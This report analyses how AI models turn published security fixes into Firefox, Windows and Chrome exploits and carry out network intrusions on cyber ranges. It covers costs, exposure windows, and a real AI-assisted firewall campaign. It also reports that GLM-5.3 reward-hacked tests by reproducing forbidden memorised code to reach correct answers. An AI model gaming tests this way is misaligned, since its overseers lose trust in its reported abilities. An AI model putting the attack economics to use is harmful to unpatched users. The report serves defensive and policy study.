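*LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of AI on disclosed flaws. Models tried to exploit 15 flaws in open-source software, many of them in web applications, using the public description of each. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, exploited 13. GPT-3.5 and the eight open-weight models exploited none. Without the descriptions, GPT-4 exploited only one.

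GPT-4 relied on a description of each flaw to exploit it, and an attacker can get much the same information from a published fix. But in 2024 only a closed model could use such a description, and the flaws were far easier to exploit than those in a modern browser or operating system.

In June 2026, Xiao and colleagues tested models on much harder software and measured crashes and exploits separately. They used 18 security fixes to SpiderMonkey, the part of Firefox that runs the JavaScript code in web pages. Each model got the changed code, the name of the affected component, Mozilla's severity rating, and copies of SpiderMonkey from before and after the fix. The researchers removed the test that Mozilla's developers had added with each fix, because such a test can show how to trigger the flaw. The models had no internet access, and Anthropic turned off its safeguards. Each model had three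 tries at every flaw.

A crash counted only if the model's input crashed the old version and left the new one running, which ruled out crashes from unrelated flaws. To show it had built an exploit, the model had to read a secret from a file that JavaScript code shouldn't be able to reach, again on the old version only.

In the second half of the study, the models attacked 21 flaws that Microsoft had fixed in January and February 2026 in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. Microsoft doesn't publish the source code, so the models worked from the compiled programs, partial reconstructions made with standard tools, and Microsoft's short advisories. All 21 let someone who already has a limited account on a machine take complete control of it, so an intruder would first need another way to get in.

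| | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox crashes (18 flaws) | 14 | 11 |
| Firefox exploits | 8 | 2 |
| Windows crashes (21 flaws) | 18 | 15 |
| Windows exploits | 8 | 0 |

Crash counts alone understate the gap between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview. Opus 4.8 caused about four-fifths as many crashes in both halves of the study, but it built only a quarter as many Firefox exploits and none for Windows. It came close several times on Windows, assembling most of the pieces of an exploit but failing to combine them. The older models did worse. On Firefox, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 (a smaller Anthropic model) built one exploit each, and Opus 4.5 caused two crashes but built no exploits.

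A test that measures only crashes would therefore set the threshold for exploiting fixes too low. The results also support Anthropic's claim that Mythos Preview stood out at building exploits, since Opus 4.8, which was generally available, could already trigger most of these flaws.

Mythos Preview was also fast. It produced its first Firefox crash in about 12 minutes, its first exploit in just under an hour, and all eight exploits in roughly 12 hours. The fix it used for the first exploit was public for 18 days before Mozilla released a Firefox version containing it. On Windows, Mythos Preview caused its 18 crashes within six hours, at a cost of about $2,200. The eight exploits cost $15,700, or about $2,000 each.

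The Windows results also cast some doubt on the ratings companies use to decide which fixes to install first. Microsoft rates how likely attackers are to exploit each flaw, and it had put 14 of the 21 in its two lowest categories, "less likely" and "unlikely". Mythos Preview caused a crash with 13 of those 14. The model turned fewer than half of its Windows crashes into exploits, so the crashes alone don't prove the ratings wrong. But it built an exploit for at least one flaw rated "unlikely", and Xiao and colleagues suggest that Microsoft may have to recalibrate a rating system designed around human researchers.

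### One exploit can be enough

A score of one exploit in 18 may be enough for an attacker. Someone who hasn't installed an update is usually exposed to all the flaws it fixes, so an attacker needs to exploit only one of them.

By that standard, Opus 4.6 was already useful in February 2026, and an open-weight model may have been by June. CAISI found GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, so GLM-5.2 might also have built an exploit from one of the 18 fixes. That is a guess based on overall scores, and a model with similar scores could easily have built none. The models also varied greatly in consistency. When Xiao and colleagues gave the three best models 50 tries at each Firefox flaw, Mythos Preview caused the crash every time for seven flaws, while Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 each did so for one.

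The Firefox exploits also fell short of a complete attack. Xiao and colleagues ran the JavaScript engine outside the browser. In Firefox, each web page runs in a sandbox, a restricted process that can't freely read the user's files. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that its reports of sandbox escapes assume an attacker has already taken over the page's process with a separate flaw. So an attacker normally needs at least two flaws, one to take over the process and another to escape the sandbox.

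### An open-weight model against the whole browser

In the autumn of 2026, Ament and colleagues at Epoch AI ran the fuller test with GLM-5.3. According to KIberblick, for each Firefox release they gave the model that version of the browser, a few simple tools and everything that was public on the release date. They told it to look for fixes that Mozilla had added to its public code but hadn't yet put in the release. The model then had to recognise the security fixes among the ordinary changes, decide which flaws to use and combine them, all without help.

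The goal was a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker as soon as the page loaded. Lee (2026) calls the results one-click exploits in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, the full report on the experiment. An attacker who could read files this way could steal saved passwords, or the cookies that keep a user logged in to a website.

GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions current between 17 September and 26 October (156.0 to 158.0.1), taking between 12 and 48 hours each time.

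In one attempt that Ament and colleagues describe, GLM-5.3 noticed an upcoming fix for a memory bug and used the flaw to read and change memory inside Firefox, but the browser's protections still kept it from the file. The model worked out why its attempts were crashing, dropped approaches that failed and added stages until the attack worked. Opus 4.8 had failed to combine stages in this way on Windows.

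The two experiments differed too much to show that GLM-5.3 is the better model. Epoch AI's task was harder because it used the whole browser and the model had to find the relevant fixes itself, but the model had up to two days. Xiao and colleagues pointed each model to the right change and limited every try to three million tokens. With more time, Opus 4.8 might have built more exploits.

Each success cost about $1,000 in computing, but Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 in total to imitate an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources. That is more than $16,000 for each of the six versions, which few such hackers could afford. Some of the money went to preliminary tests and a realistic offline environment, and a real attacker might not need all of that. The setup is also reusable. An attacker who spent $100,000 on preparation and then attacked every weekly release for a year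 would pay about $2,900 per version, including the $1,000 for each attack. If someone published a working setup, other attackers would pay little more than $1,000 per version.

### Does an attack with an unpublished flaw still count?

KIberblick reports that the attacks on the most recent versions needed a second, unpublished flaw to turn limited control of the browser into access to files, and that GLM-5.3 found this flaw again by itself in every attempt. Finding an unpublished flaw is zero-day work, so these attacks were partly n-day and partly zero-day.

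The label doesn't matter to an attacker who wants Firefox users' files, because the same downloadable model did both parts, but it does matter for judging what GLM-5.3 could do next. The six successes share an ingredient, so they are weaker evidence than six independent ones would be. Epoch AI expects Mozilla's fix for the second flaw, in Firefox 159.0, to make similar attacks substantially harder, but it is not known whether they would work against that version.

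The experiment therefore more strongly supports the narrower claim that GLM-5.3 can pick a security fix out of Mozilla's public code and exploit the flaw it repairs to gain some control inside the browser. Whether it can then reach the user's files depends on whether it can get a second flaw.

An attacker could also find the second flaw from a published fix. *Firefox 158 Patches 77 Flaws, Including Sandbox Escapes* (eSecurity Planet, 2026) reports that the release fixed both memory bugs and sandbox escapes. If both kinds of fix are public before the release that contains them, the attacker may be able to build the whole attack from published material, without a zero-day.

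The zero-day also shows that defenders can't assume a weaker model will find nothing in code that a stronger one has already searched. Mozilla had been searching Firefox with Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models since February, and an open-weight model still found a usable flaw that search had missed. This was only one flaw, and Mozilla's search had removed hundreds of others.

### How Mozilla is responding

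*Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии* (Antipov, 2026), an article on the Russian site SecurityLab, describes how Mozilla plans to deal with this kind of attack. Mozilla had already halved its release cycle and moved to weekly updates. It has also gone back to keeping the tests for security fixes secret until the fixes ship. This denies attackers a useful clue, but it won't stop the strongest models, since Mythos Preview caused its 14 Firefox crashes without those tests, which Xiao and colleagues had removed.

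The newer idea is to release fixes for different layers of the browser at different times. Suppose Mozilla publishes a fix for a memory bug this week and a fix for a sandbox escape only after most users have installed the first. An attacker can then learn about only one of the two flaws at a time from public code, and has to find the other without help. Ament and colleagues similarly advise developers not to patch several flaws at once if an attacker could combine them.

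Staggering the fixes would have done little to stop GLM-5.3 in September and October, because it found a missing part of the exploit, an unpublished flaw, by itself. The plan works only if such flaws are rare, and Mozilla is counting on its own searches with frontier models to make them rare. Here a head start does help with n-days, because attackers can't pair a published fix with a hidden sandbox escape that defenders have already removed.

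Staggering also carries a risk, because anyone who discovers a flaw independently can exploit it while Mozilla holds back the fix. Bobby Holley, the engineer who set out the plan, says Mozilla doesn't want to slow down its repairs, and the company has given no date for the change.

Releasing fixes faster is simpler, but it also has limits, because browsers need several days of testing before a release and not every user updates immediately. Silvanovich describes emergency systems that large companies use to fix urgent flaws much faster than usual. These systems handle small numbers of flaws, so they would suit one dangerous bug better than a release with 77 fixes.

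### How long a machine stays exposed

A machine is exposed to a published flaw from the day an exploit exists until the day its owner installs the fix. Counting both from the day the fix becomes public,

exposure = time until installation − time to build an exploit,

or zero if the installation comes first.

The table shows the exposure in days for three different times taken to build an exploit. Thirty days represents the time experts needed in the past. Two days is the time limit Epoch AI set for GLM-5.3, and half a day is the model's fastest success.

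| System | Fix installed after | Exploit in 30 days | Exploit in 2 days | Exploit in half a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser with weekly releases | 7 days | 0 | 5 | 6.5 |
| Firefox fixes of early 2026 (median wait for release) | 19 days | 0 | 17 | 18.5 |
| Windows PC offered the update on day 7 and restarted at once | 7 days | 0 | 5 | 6.5 |
| Windows PC left until the forced restart | 11 days | 0 | 9 | 10.5 |
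| Device that gets its fix after six months | 180 days | 150 | 178 | 179.5 |

The Windows rows use the schedule of Autopatch, Microsoft's automatic patching service. About a tenth of machines wait longer than the first Windows row indicates. Nobody has published a test in which an open-weight model built Windows kernel exploits. Mythos Preview built them in hours, and Xiao and colleagues calculate that it would have finished all eight before any machine on Autopatch's schedule received the update.

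Faster exploits make the biggest difference to owners who update promptly. A Windows PC that restarts on day 11 goes from no exposure to more than a week. The neglected device was already exposed for about five months, and a faster attacker adds only one more month. AI increases the danger to that device mainly by letting attackers exploit flaws they previously had no time to work on.

Weekly releases are less safe than they appear in the table, because each week brings new fixes. The six Firefox versions in Epoch AI's experiment covered 40 days. If an attacker had started on each version the day it came out and always needed the full 48 hours, an attack on the current version would have existed for 28 of those days, even against users who updated immediately. If the attacker had always matched the fastest time, it would have existed for 37 days.

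These sums leave out everything an attacker does besides building the exploit. Xiao and colleagues point out that finding targets, delivering the exploit and avoiding detection also take time. If those steps added three days, a browser that updates weekly would be exposed for two days instead of five, but the change would be negligible for the device that waits six months for a fix. An attacker can also do some of this work in advance, for example by preparing a website before the exploit is ready.

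### What happens to a head start

A head start can create a very large supply of n-days. Holley said in April 2026 that Firefox 150 fixed 271 flaws found with an early version of Mythos Preview (quoted in Willison, 2026). Antipov reports that since February Mozilla has issued more than seven times as many security fixes as in the same period of 2025. Mozilla has also seen signs that GLM-5.3 can turn some fixes for flaws found by stronger models into exploits.

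More fixes give an attacker more chances. Suppose a model has a one in 18 chance of exploiting each fix, the rate Opus 4.6 achieved, and that the chances are independent. With ten fixes in a release, the model has a 44% chance of exploiting at least one. With 70, it has a 98% chance. Real fixes aren't independent, and the rate comes from one part of one browser, but the example shows how a mediocre model can become good enough, without improving, when a release contains more fixes.

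Whether a fix arrives in time depends on the date of the update as well as on the date of the discovery. Suppose a fix becomes public on day P, a device receives it I days later, and open-weight models become able to exploit it on day T. The device escapes those models altogether only if

P + I ≤ T.

In other words, the maintainers have to publish the fix at least I days before the head start ends.

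Most Firefox users probably installed April's 271 fixes before GLM-5.3's weights came out in late August, about four months later. But an information kiosk that runs Firefox and gets updates six months late would receive those fixes in the second half of October, after attackers had been able to use GLM-5.3 for about seven weeks. When Mozilla published its September fixes, attackers could already use the model, so users had no head start in installing them.

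The head start, from the announcement of Mythos Preview to the release of GLM-5.3's weights, lasted about 143 days. A device that always takes 180 days to receive a fix could not have received any fix made during that period before the weights were released. Defenders would have needed a longer head start or faster updates to protect such devices completely.

The repairs were still worth making for a browser that updates quickly, and Mozilla believes early access let it find many deep flaws before attackers had comparable tools. The choice is harder for makers of products that update slowly. Publishing a fix reveals a flaw that attackers might not have found for months, but keeping the flaw secret leaves every customer vulnerable to anyone who finds it. As open-weight models get better at finding flaws by themselves, secrecy will protect customers for less time, and the case for publishing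 will get stronger.

### Which software is within reach

By October 2026, an open-weight model could turn a published fix into an exploit for Firefox, with the help of one zero-day in the most recent versions. Ament and colleagues failed against Chrome, so the result doesn't automatically carry over to every browser.

This ability probably carries over to a good deal of other open-source software. Xiao and colleagues chose Firefox partly because it's close to the best case for defenders. It updates itself, and Mozilla ships fixes quickly. Many other programs have neither a sandbox nor automatic updates. But an attacker would have to prepare a new setup for each program, and a flaw in a rarely used program may not be worth the effort.

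It is less certain that open-weight models can turn fixes for Windows and other closed products into exploits. Mythos Preview crossed the threshold for the Windows kernel, but the best Anthropic model on general sale in June built no exploit for it. Ament and colleagues haven't tested open-weight models on closed software, though they expect the threat to grow as those models improve. GLM-5.3 may already be good enough, since it is much stronger than GLM-5.2. Until someone tests this, defenders who rely on keeping their source code secret are taking a risk.

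According to KIberblick, Epoch AI worries most about router firmware and phone operating systems, where updates often take weeks or months. Many of these devices run on the Linux kernel, whose source code is public. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* reported in November that OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber had reproduced 1,724 Linux kernel flaws and built 948 working exploits. Like the Windows exploits, these give full control to an attacker who already has some access. If open-weight models stay six to seven months behind, as Barry estimates, attackers could download a model with this ability by May or June 2027. For a device that waits six months for updates, fixes would need to be on the way by December 2026 at the latest.

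## The ability to break into poorly defended networks

An exploit rarely gives an attacker direct access to anything worth stealing. A criminal who takes over a company's firewall controls one device, while the customer records, backups and administrators' accounts are elsewhere on the network. To reach them, the criminal has to map the network, collect passwords, move from machine to machine and recover when something fails. Many networks make this fairly easy because their owners reuse passwords, leave old flaws unpatched and have nobody watching for intruders. An open-weight model that could get through such a network would be useful to a ransomware group even if it couldn't build a browser exploit.

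### What a cyber range tests

Testers measure this ability in a cyber range, a simulated network in which a model has to carry out a whole intrusion. AISI's main one, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network of about 20 machines divided into four zones. The attack has 32 steps, each depending on earlier ones, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network, so the range doesn't test the initial break-in. Each model gets ten runs, and AISI counts how many steps it completes.

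The range has no defenders or defensive software, and a model isn't penalized for actions that would set off alarms. A model that completes "The Last Ones" might therefore be caught within minutes at a large bank. The missing defenders matter less for a small firm with no security staff, though even there ordinary antivirus software might block an attack that works on the range. The range's builders also made sure that there is a path to the end, and a real network may not have one.

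### How far open-weight models got

On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, about as far as Opus 4.5. It kept pace with the newer Opus 4.6 up to that point and then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that AISI doesn't count as a frontier model for hacking. DeepSeek V4-Pro had matched Opus 4.5 on AISI's short tasks, so it fell much further behind when it had to complete many steps in sequence.

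Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average in July 2026 and completed the range in one of its ten runs. The other nine runs must have averaged about step 15, just under halfway. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once someone gives it access. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* cautions that the completed run doesn't show how reliably the model could attack real corporate networks. Even on the range, one success in ten runs is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%.

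Closed models had improved by then. In the spring, GPT-5.5 completed the range in two of ten runs, becoming the second model to do so, after Mythos Preview, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. By July, four publicly released closed models had completed it, the best two in six and seven of ten runs.

Moonshot AI had promised to release Kimi K3's weights by 27 July, 111 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. That gap was roughly the head start against attackers who would settle for an occasional success on a network like this one.

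### Why partial progress is hard to read

A model can stop at a step because it lacks the skill to break into the next server, or because it fails to use a password it found earlier or keeps repeating an approach that failed. AISI warns that its step counts can't distinguish weak hacking skill from weak persistence. An attacker would need to replace a model that lacks skill, but may be able to fix the other failures with a better harness or a person who steps in to correct the model.

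GLM-5.2 seems to have tended to lose track of earlier steps in long attacks. Irregular tested it on CyScenarioBench, a separate set of multi-stage attacks, and it completed none of them. It often scouted the target or carried out an early exploit but couldn't build on that progress, even though it had roughly matched Opus 4.6 on short tasks.

Small gains in reliability at each step can greatly increase a model's chance of completing a long attack. If a model has a 93% chance of completing each of 32 steps, it completes all of them about 10% of the time. At 98% per step, it completes them all about 52% of the time. Real steps vary in difficulty, so this is only a rough guide, but it shows how a model that rarely finishes an attack could soon finish half of them without learning new techniques.

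An attack that a model can't finish may still be useful to an expert who can. If each of the 32 steps takes the expert the same amount of time, GLM-5.2's 11 steps would save about 7 of the 20 hours, and Kimi K3's 17 would save more than 10. In a 40-hour week, the expert could complete two such attacks alone, three with GLM-5.2 or four with Kimi K3. The later steps may well take longer, which would reduce the saving. A novice who can't continue from step 11 gains much less, unless another criminal will pay for access to the partly compromised network.

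### GLM-5.3 and longer attacks

GLM-5.3 did better than GLM-5.2 on Irregular's multi-stage attack scenarios. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of the 13 scenarios at least once and refused none. The scenarios draw on real incidents and require a model to choose a route, coordinate steps that depend on each other and recover from failures. GLM-5.3 worked across several machines and fixed its own scripts when they broke. *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that this was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, although GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models.

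Irregular had seen similar progress in closed models, starting with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, about eight months before the release of GLM-5.3's weights. This suggests that open-weight models lag further behind closed ones in sustained attacks than the four to seven months AISI measured for GLM-5.2, but three completed scenarios are too few for a precise estimate.

Irregular also tested whether GLM-5.3 could find flaws planted in open-source code. Code that the model remembered from training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. The tests allowed this, but it means the scores probably overstate how well the model would do on unfamiliar code. Remembering the original code would still be as useful as reasoning to an attacker whose target runs the same open-source software. The cheating in Pogorelec's title took place in separate tests, where the model repeatedly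 reproduced code from memory despite being forbidden to, and used it to reach correct answers.

### Booz Allen's Cyber Weapon Index

*The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by the American consulting firm Booz Allen, also tested intrusions from the outside. Each of 18 models controlled an attacking computer without a harness. Their target was a network run with Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing a company's accounts and permissions. One version of the test included a stolen login, and the other did not. The intrusion score measures how far the model got towards an administrator's control of the whole network. Booz Allen checked this against the network's logs, so a model couldn't earn points by claiming success.

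A second score measures how well a model finds flaws in software without seeing its source code. The overall index is the average of the two scores.

| Model | Finding flaws | Intrusion | Furthest stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos | 74 | 86 | Full control |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | 27 | 47 | Full control |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 38 | 38 | Moving between machines |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (open-weight) | 13 | 34 | Moving between machines |
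| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 | 27 | First access |

For poorly defended networks, the intrusion score is more informative than the overall index, because attackers can get into them with old flaws or stolen passwords. GLM-5.2 beat Kimi K3 on this score, although Kimi K3 got further in "The Last Ones". The two tests use different networks and setups, so an attacker couldn't tell from either one which model would do better against a particular company.

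About two-thirds of the 18 models reliably got into the network without a stolen login, but only Mythos reliably took full control of it. Sanabria reads the charts as showing that GLM-5.2 took control only occasionally, and assumes that nobody was trying to stop the models. Booz Allen calls the network "defended", but mentions its intrusion sensors only as a way to verify what the models did.

The ranking also leaves out how much a harness can improve a model. Booz Allen found that a Claude Sonnet model rivalled Mythos once it had an attack harness. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* puts that model 15th in the original table. Booz Allen hadn't tested open-weight models with harnesses built for them, but it strongly suspected that some pairing of model and harness could already complete the whole attack. If so, GLM-5.2's score of 47 understates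 what an attacker with a good harness could do with it.

Booz Allen sells AI security products, so it has a commercial interest in such findings. ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen Report Finds AI Model Can Run Full Intrusion Unaided* mentions a new product in that line, and the report itself advertises defensive methods that cut AI attackers' success by more than 95% in the firm's own tests. The scores for individual models are more useful than the report's warnings because they come from logs and show many models failing.

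By 28 October the index covered 30 models, according to Booz Allen (2026). GLM-5.3-Flash, which people can run on their own computers, scored 70 for intrusion. The previous best score for a Chinese model was well below that, at 47, and only Mythos had scored above 70 in the first ranking. The leader in October, Claude Opus 5, took full control in every attempt, with and without a stolen login.

### Cheaper models and second attempts

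Noah Lebovic, who tests AI models' hacking skills, used ten break-in scenarios with targets such as a shop, a bank and a camera. To get full marks, a model had to find and exploit the flaw by itself. *DeepSeek v4 thinks different, which increases open-weight hacking capabilities* (Lebovic, 2026) reports that DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse overall than GLM-5.1, the predecessor of GLM-5.2, but approached the scenarios differently. When Lebovic took the better of the two models' results for each scenario, the combined results matched those of Claude Opus 4.7.

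Picking the better of the two results gives the pair twice as many attempts, but an attacker can do the same by trying the second model whenever the first one fails. Lebovic points out that the cheaper models leave plenty of money for another attempt. The result dates from 28 April, three weeks after the announcement of Mythos Preview. So for break-ins of this kind, anyone could already download the equivalent of a strong closed model. But finding a way into one application is a much shorter job than crossing a 20-machine network.

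The security company XBOW saw a similar change in less expensive models, both open-weight and closed. Its head of AI, Albert Ziegler, said these models were "crossing a certain threshold" rather than catching up with the frontier (Johnson, 2026, *AI’s ‘middle class’ has gotten dramatically better at hacking*). Half a year earlier, an open-weight model would lose track during a long task, so giving it more time achieved little. By August, models such as GLM-5.2 could use the extra time and sometimes overtake a more expensive frontier model.

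More attempts help only when failures are partly due to luck. A model with a 20% chance of success on each independent attempt has a 67% chance of succeeding at least once in five. When a model always gets stuck at the same step, switching to a different model may help more, as in Lebovic's test. On a real network, failed attempts can also alert the owner, so repeated attempts with a cheap model work best where nobody is monitoring alerts.

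### Six hundred firewalls

Amazon's security team uncovered a campaign against poorly defended networks in early 2026. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes how a Russian-speaking attacker got into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls, about 15 a day, in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February. The attacker, either one person or a very small group, apparently wanted money and had low to medium technical skill.

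Fortinet's FortiGate firewalls stand between an organisation's network and the internet. Amazon saw no sign that the attacker exploited a flaw in them. The owners had left the firewalls' management pages open to the internet, with weak or reused passwords and no second login check. The attacker searched for such pages automatically and tried common passwords.

Each firewall held a description of the network behind it and passwords for remote access. The attacker used these to enter some of the victims' internal networks, and in several organisations took over Active Directory and copied the complete database of logins. The attacker then targeted the servers that store backups, which suggested a plan to deploy ransomware, but Amazon doesn't report that any was deployed.

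The attacker used at least two commercial AI services, one to write most of the software and plan the attacks, and another for help moving through a particular network. In one case the attacker gave a service the full layout of a victim's network, along with working passwords, and asked for a step-by-step plan to reach more machines. Amazon thought the amount of custom software would normally point to a well-funded development team, although much of the code was crude and broke in unusual situations.

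The attacker did badly when a target differed from what the plan assumed. The AI services supplied technically correct commands, but the attacker couldn't work out why an exploit had failed or think of another way in. The attacker's notes record failures against patched services and closed connections, and describe one victim's most important systems as "well-protected". After such failures, the attacker usually moved on to an easier target.

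Amazon learned this because the attacker had left plans, stolen passwords and source code unencrypted on a publicly accessible server. Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Cyber Threat Actor Uses GenAI to Compromise Fortinet Firewalls* repeats the main findings and dates Amazon's report to 20 February, but its information comes from Amazon.

### What level of model the campaign needed

Trying common passwords on hundreds of login pages doesn't require AI. AI was more useful for writing the software that sorted the stolen files, mapped the networks and kept track of hundreds of victims. It also gave a weak hacker a plan to follow after getting in.

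The campaign can't have required models more capable than the best commercial ones available at the time, which for most of the campaign were models such as Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. DeepSeek V4-Pro, released in April, matched Opus 4.5 on AISI's short tasks, and in June GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.5 on the long network attack. So an attacker could probably have run a similar campaign with open-weight models by April, and almost certainly by June.

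Open-weight models may have been good enough in January, too. The jobs were mostly ordinary programming and well-known techniques, and the attacker got by with unreliable code. A short online summary with the same title as Amazon's account, *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale*, lists DeepSeek and Claude among the tools. If that's right, DeepSeek, which develops open-weight models, supplied some of the help. But Amazon doesn't name either tool, so this is weak evidence.

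There is no evidence that an open-weight model of January 2026 could have run the whole campaign alone after a single instruction. DeepSeek's generation of models before V4 made no real progress in Lebovic's scenarios, and its smaller V4 model never completed an exploit. But the campaign didn't need a model that could work alone, because the attacker chose targets, ran the software and decided when to give up.

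### Assisting a person and working alone

By the time Glasswing began in April, open-weight models were probably good enough to help an attacker break into poorly defended networks if the attacker did part of the work. They reached that level by June at the latest, when GLM-5.2 came out. The head start against such attackers was therefore about two months at most, and possibly zero. Some of these attackers had been using closed models even earlier, as the firewall campaign shows.

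A model working alone becomes good enough later, at a date that depends on how often it has to succeed. In July, Kimi K3 could occasionally complete an attack on a weakly defended network, and by October GLM-5.3 had completed some of Irregular's harder scenarios. Occasional success is enough for an attacker with a long list of vulnerable firms. If a model succeeds on one network in ten and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 20 similar networks has an 88% chance of breaking into at least one.

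Kimi K3 started inside the network, but getting in is less of an obstacle than that suggests. Most of the models in Booz Allen's tests could get in from outside, and the firewall attacker got in by guessing passwords. No published test has had an open-weight model choose its own victims, break in and make money from the access, so it remains unproven that one could do all of this on its own.

A better model also changes what an unskilled attacker can do. The person behind the firewall campaign was stuck whenever the plan failed. GLM-5.3 can sometimes repair its scripts and look for another route. An equally unskilled attacker using it in late 2026 might have got further into networks that the original attacker abandoned, particularly where the only difficulty was an untidy or unfamiliar setup. Patched services and closed connections would still have been obstacles.

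## Well-defended targets, and lines that move

Some organisations patch quickly, limit what each account can reach and pay people to watch for break-ins. An attacker who has to get into a particular one of them can't move on to an easier victim, and may need an unpublished flaw or a route through the network that its owners have missed. How the attacker's model compares with the defenders' still matters here, because defenders with a better model may already have fixed everything the attacker's could find.

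### GLM-5.3 against Mythos Preview

GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview, the model that Anthropic withheld in April, at building browser exploits. Fasano and colleagues counted 50 working exploits in 410 attempts by GLM-5.3 (about 12%), against 56 for Mythos Preview (about 14%). Chance alone could easily produce a difference that small. But the totals don't show how many different flaws each model could exploit. Fifty exploits for the same five flaws would be much less useful to an attacker than 50 spread over 30 flaws.

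Government testers also saw a big improvement. On 17 September, CAISI judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking. On 30 October, Japan's AI Safety Institute reported that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good at building exploits as its predecessor, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Progress was fast over the summer. Kimi K3, launched in July, scored 32% on ExploitBench, according to NIST, CAISI's parent agency. That was less than a third of the way from GLM-5.2's 21.4% to Mythos Preview's 57.2%. GLM-5.3's weights came out about a month after Kimi K3's launch.

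GLM-5.3's ability to find new flaws is harder to judge. Axios reported that it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5, but CyberGym tests models on known flaws. Irregular's tests with planted flaws don't settle the question either, because GLM-5.3 relied so often on remembered code. Pogorelec reports that this code sometimes gave the model an early clue and sometimes supported a finding the model had already made.

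A model that has memorized the original code can detect changes to it. This doesn't work for a real zero-day, because the mistake is already in the version the model memorized. Irregular had seen closed models use memorized code too, so memorization doesn't necessarily distort comparisons between open-weight and closed models.

Irregular describes GLM-5.3's cheating with forbidden code as reward hacking, which means breaking a test's rules to get the result it rewards. A criminal won't care that a model breaks a test's rules, but might care if it also ignored an instruction to avoid detection inside a victim's network. Irregular worries that testers who check only whether answers are correct will credit models with skills they don't have.

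The best evidence that GLM-5.3 can find new flaws is still the unpublished flaw it used against Firefox. But even a model equal to Mythos Preview would have trailed the frontier by then. OpenAI's Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench in September, and in November Anthropic released Mythos 5.2, which it said was better at finding flaws (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*).

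### Two results on Chrome

Two teams tried to attack Chrome with GLM-5.3 models. Ament and colleagues spent around $100,000 and never got a working attack, while Anthropic got one for $20.40 at Z.ai's prices, using GLM-5.3-Flash, the smaller version of the model. The $20.40 figure comes from Le Fil IA's *Anthropic affirme que GLM-5.3, le modèle open-weight de Zhipu, égale presque Claude* (2026), an AI-written French summary of an article in The Decoder, which describes the attack as reliable.

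Part of the difference is that Ament and colleagues counted everything they spent on Chrome, including failed attempts, whereas $20.40 seems to be the cost of putting together one attack. But their budget would have paid for about 4,900 attacks at Anthropic's price. Bad luck is an unlikely explanation, so the two teams probably set different tasks.

Epoch AI asked for a complete attack using only public information, much as it had for Firefox. Le Fil IA doesn't report whether the model in Anthropic's test was given a known flaw to start from, whether that version of Chrome was up to date, or whether the attack escaped the browser's sandbox.

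Exploit tests, including ExploitBench and the one by Xiao and colleagues, often start with a known flaw. If Anthropic's test did too, GLM-5.3-Flash didn't have to find one, and if the test stopped at the JavaScript engine, the model didn't have to escape the sandbox either. This would explain most of the gap, but it is a guess based on how such tests usually work.

On that reading, the two results are consistent. A cheap exploit for a known flaw would be useful against people who haven't updated Chrome, although an attacker might still need a second flaw to reach their files. To attack people who have updated, an attacker would need GLM-5.3 to succeed at the task it failed in Epoch AI's experiment.

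### A network with no planted way in

The strongest evidence on well-defended networks concerns closed models. On 1 December 2026 AISI published results from its hardest cyber range, Zero Energy, which imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that earlier AISI ranges contained a weak route that the builders had planted for models to find. Zero Energy had no planted route. The purpose was to test whether a model could discover a route by itself, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

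The range has separate systems for office work, management and research. Administrators use dedicated workstations, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and security software runs on the machines. Each model started with a connection to the network but no account on it, and had to gain administrator control of the research systems.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. With only 12 runs, GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate could plausibly be as low as about 74%, but that is still far better than Kimi K3's one in ten on a much easier range. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra's medians were 42.6 hours and $429. The models formed hypotheses about the hardened services, ran experiments and built or repaired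 their own tools, which AISI hadn't seen in its earlier ranges.

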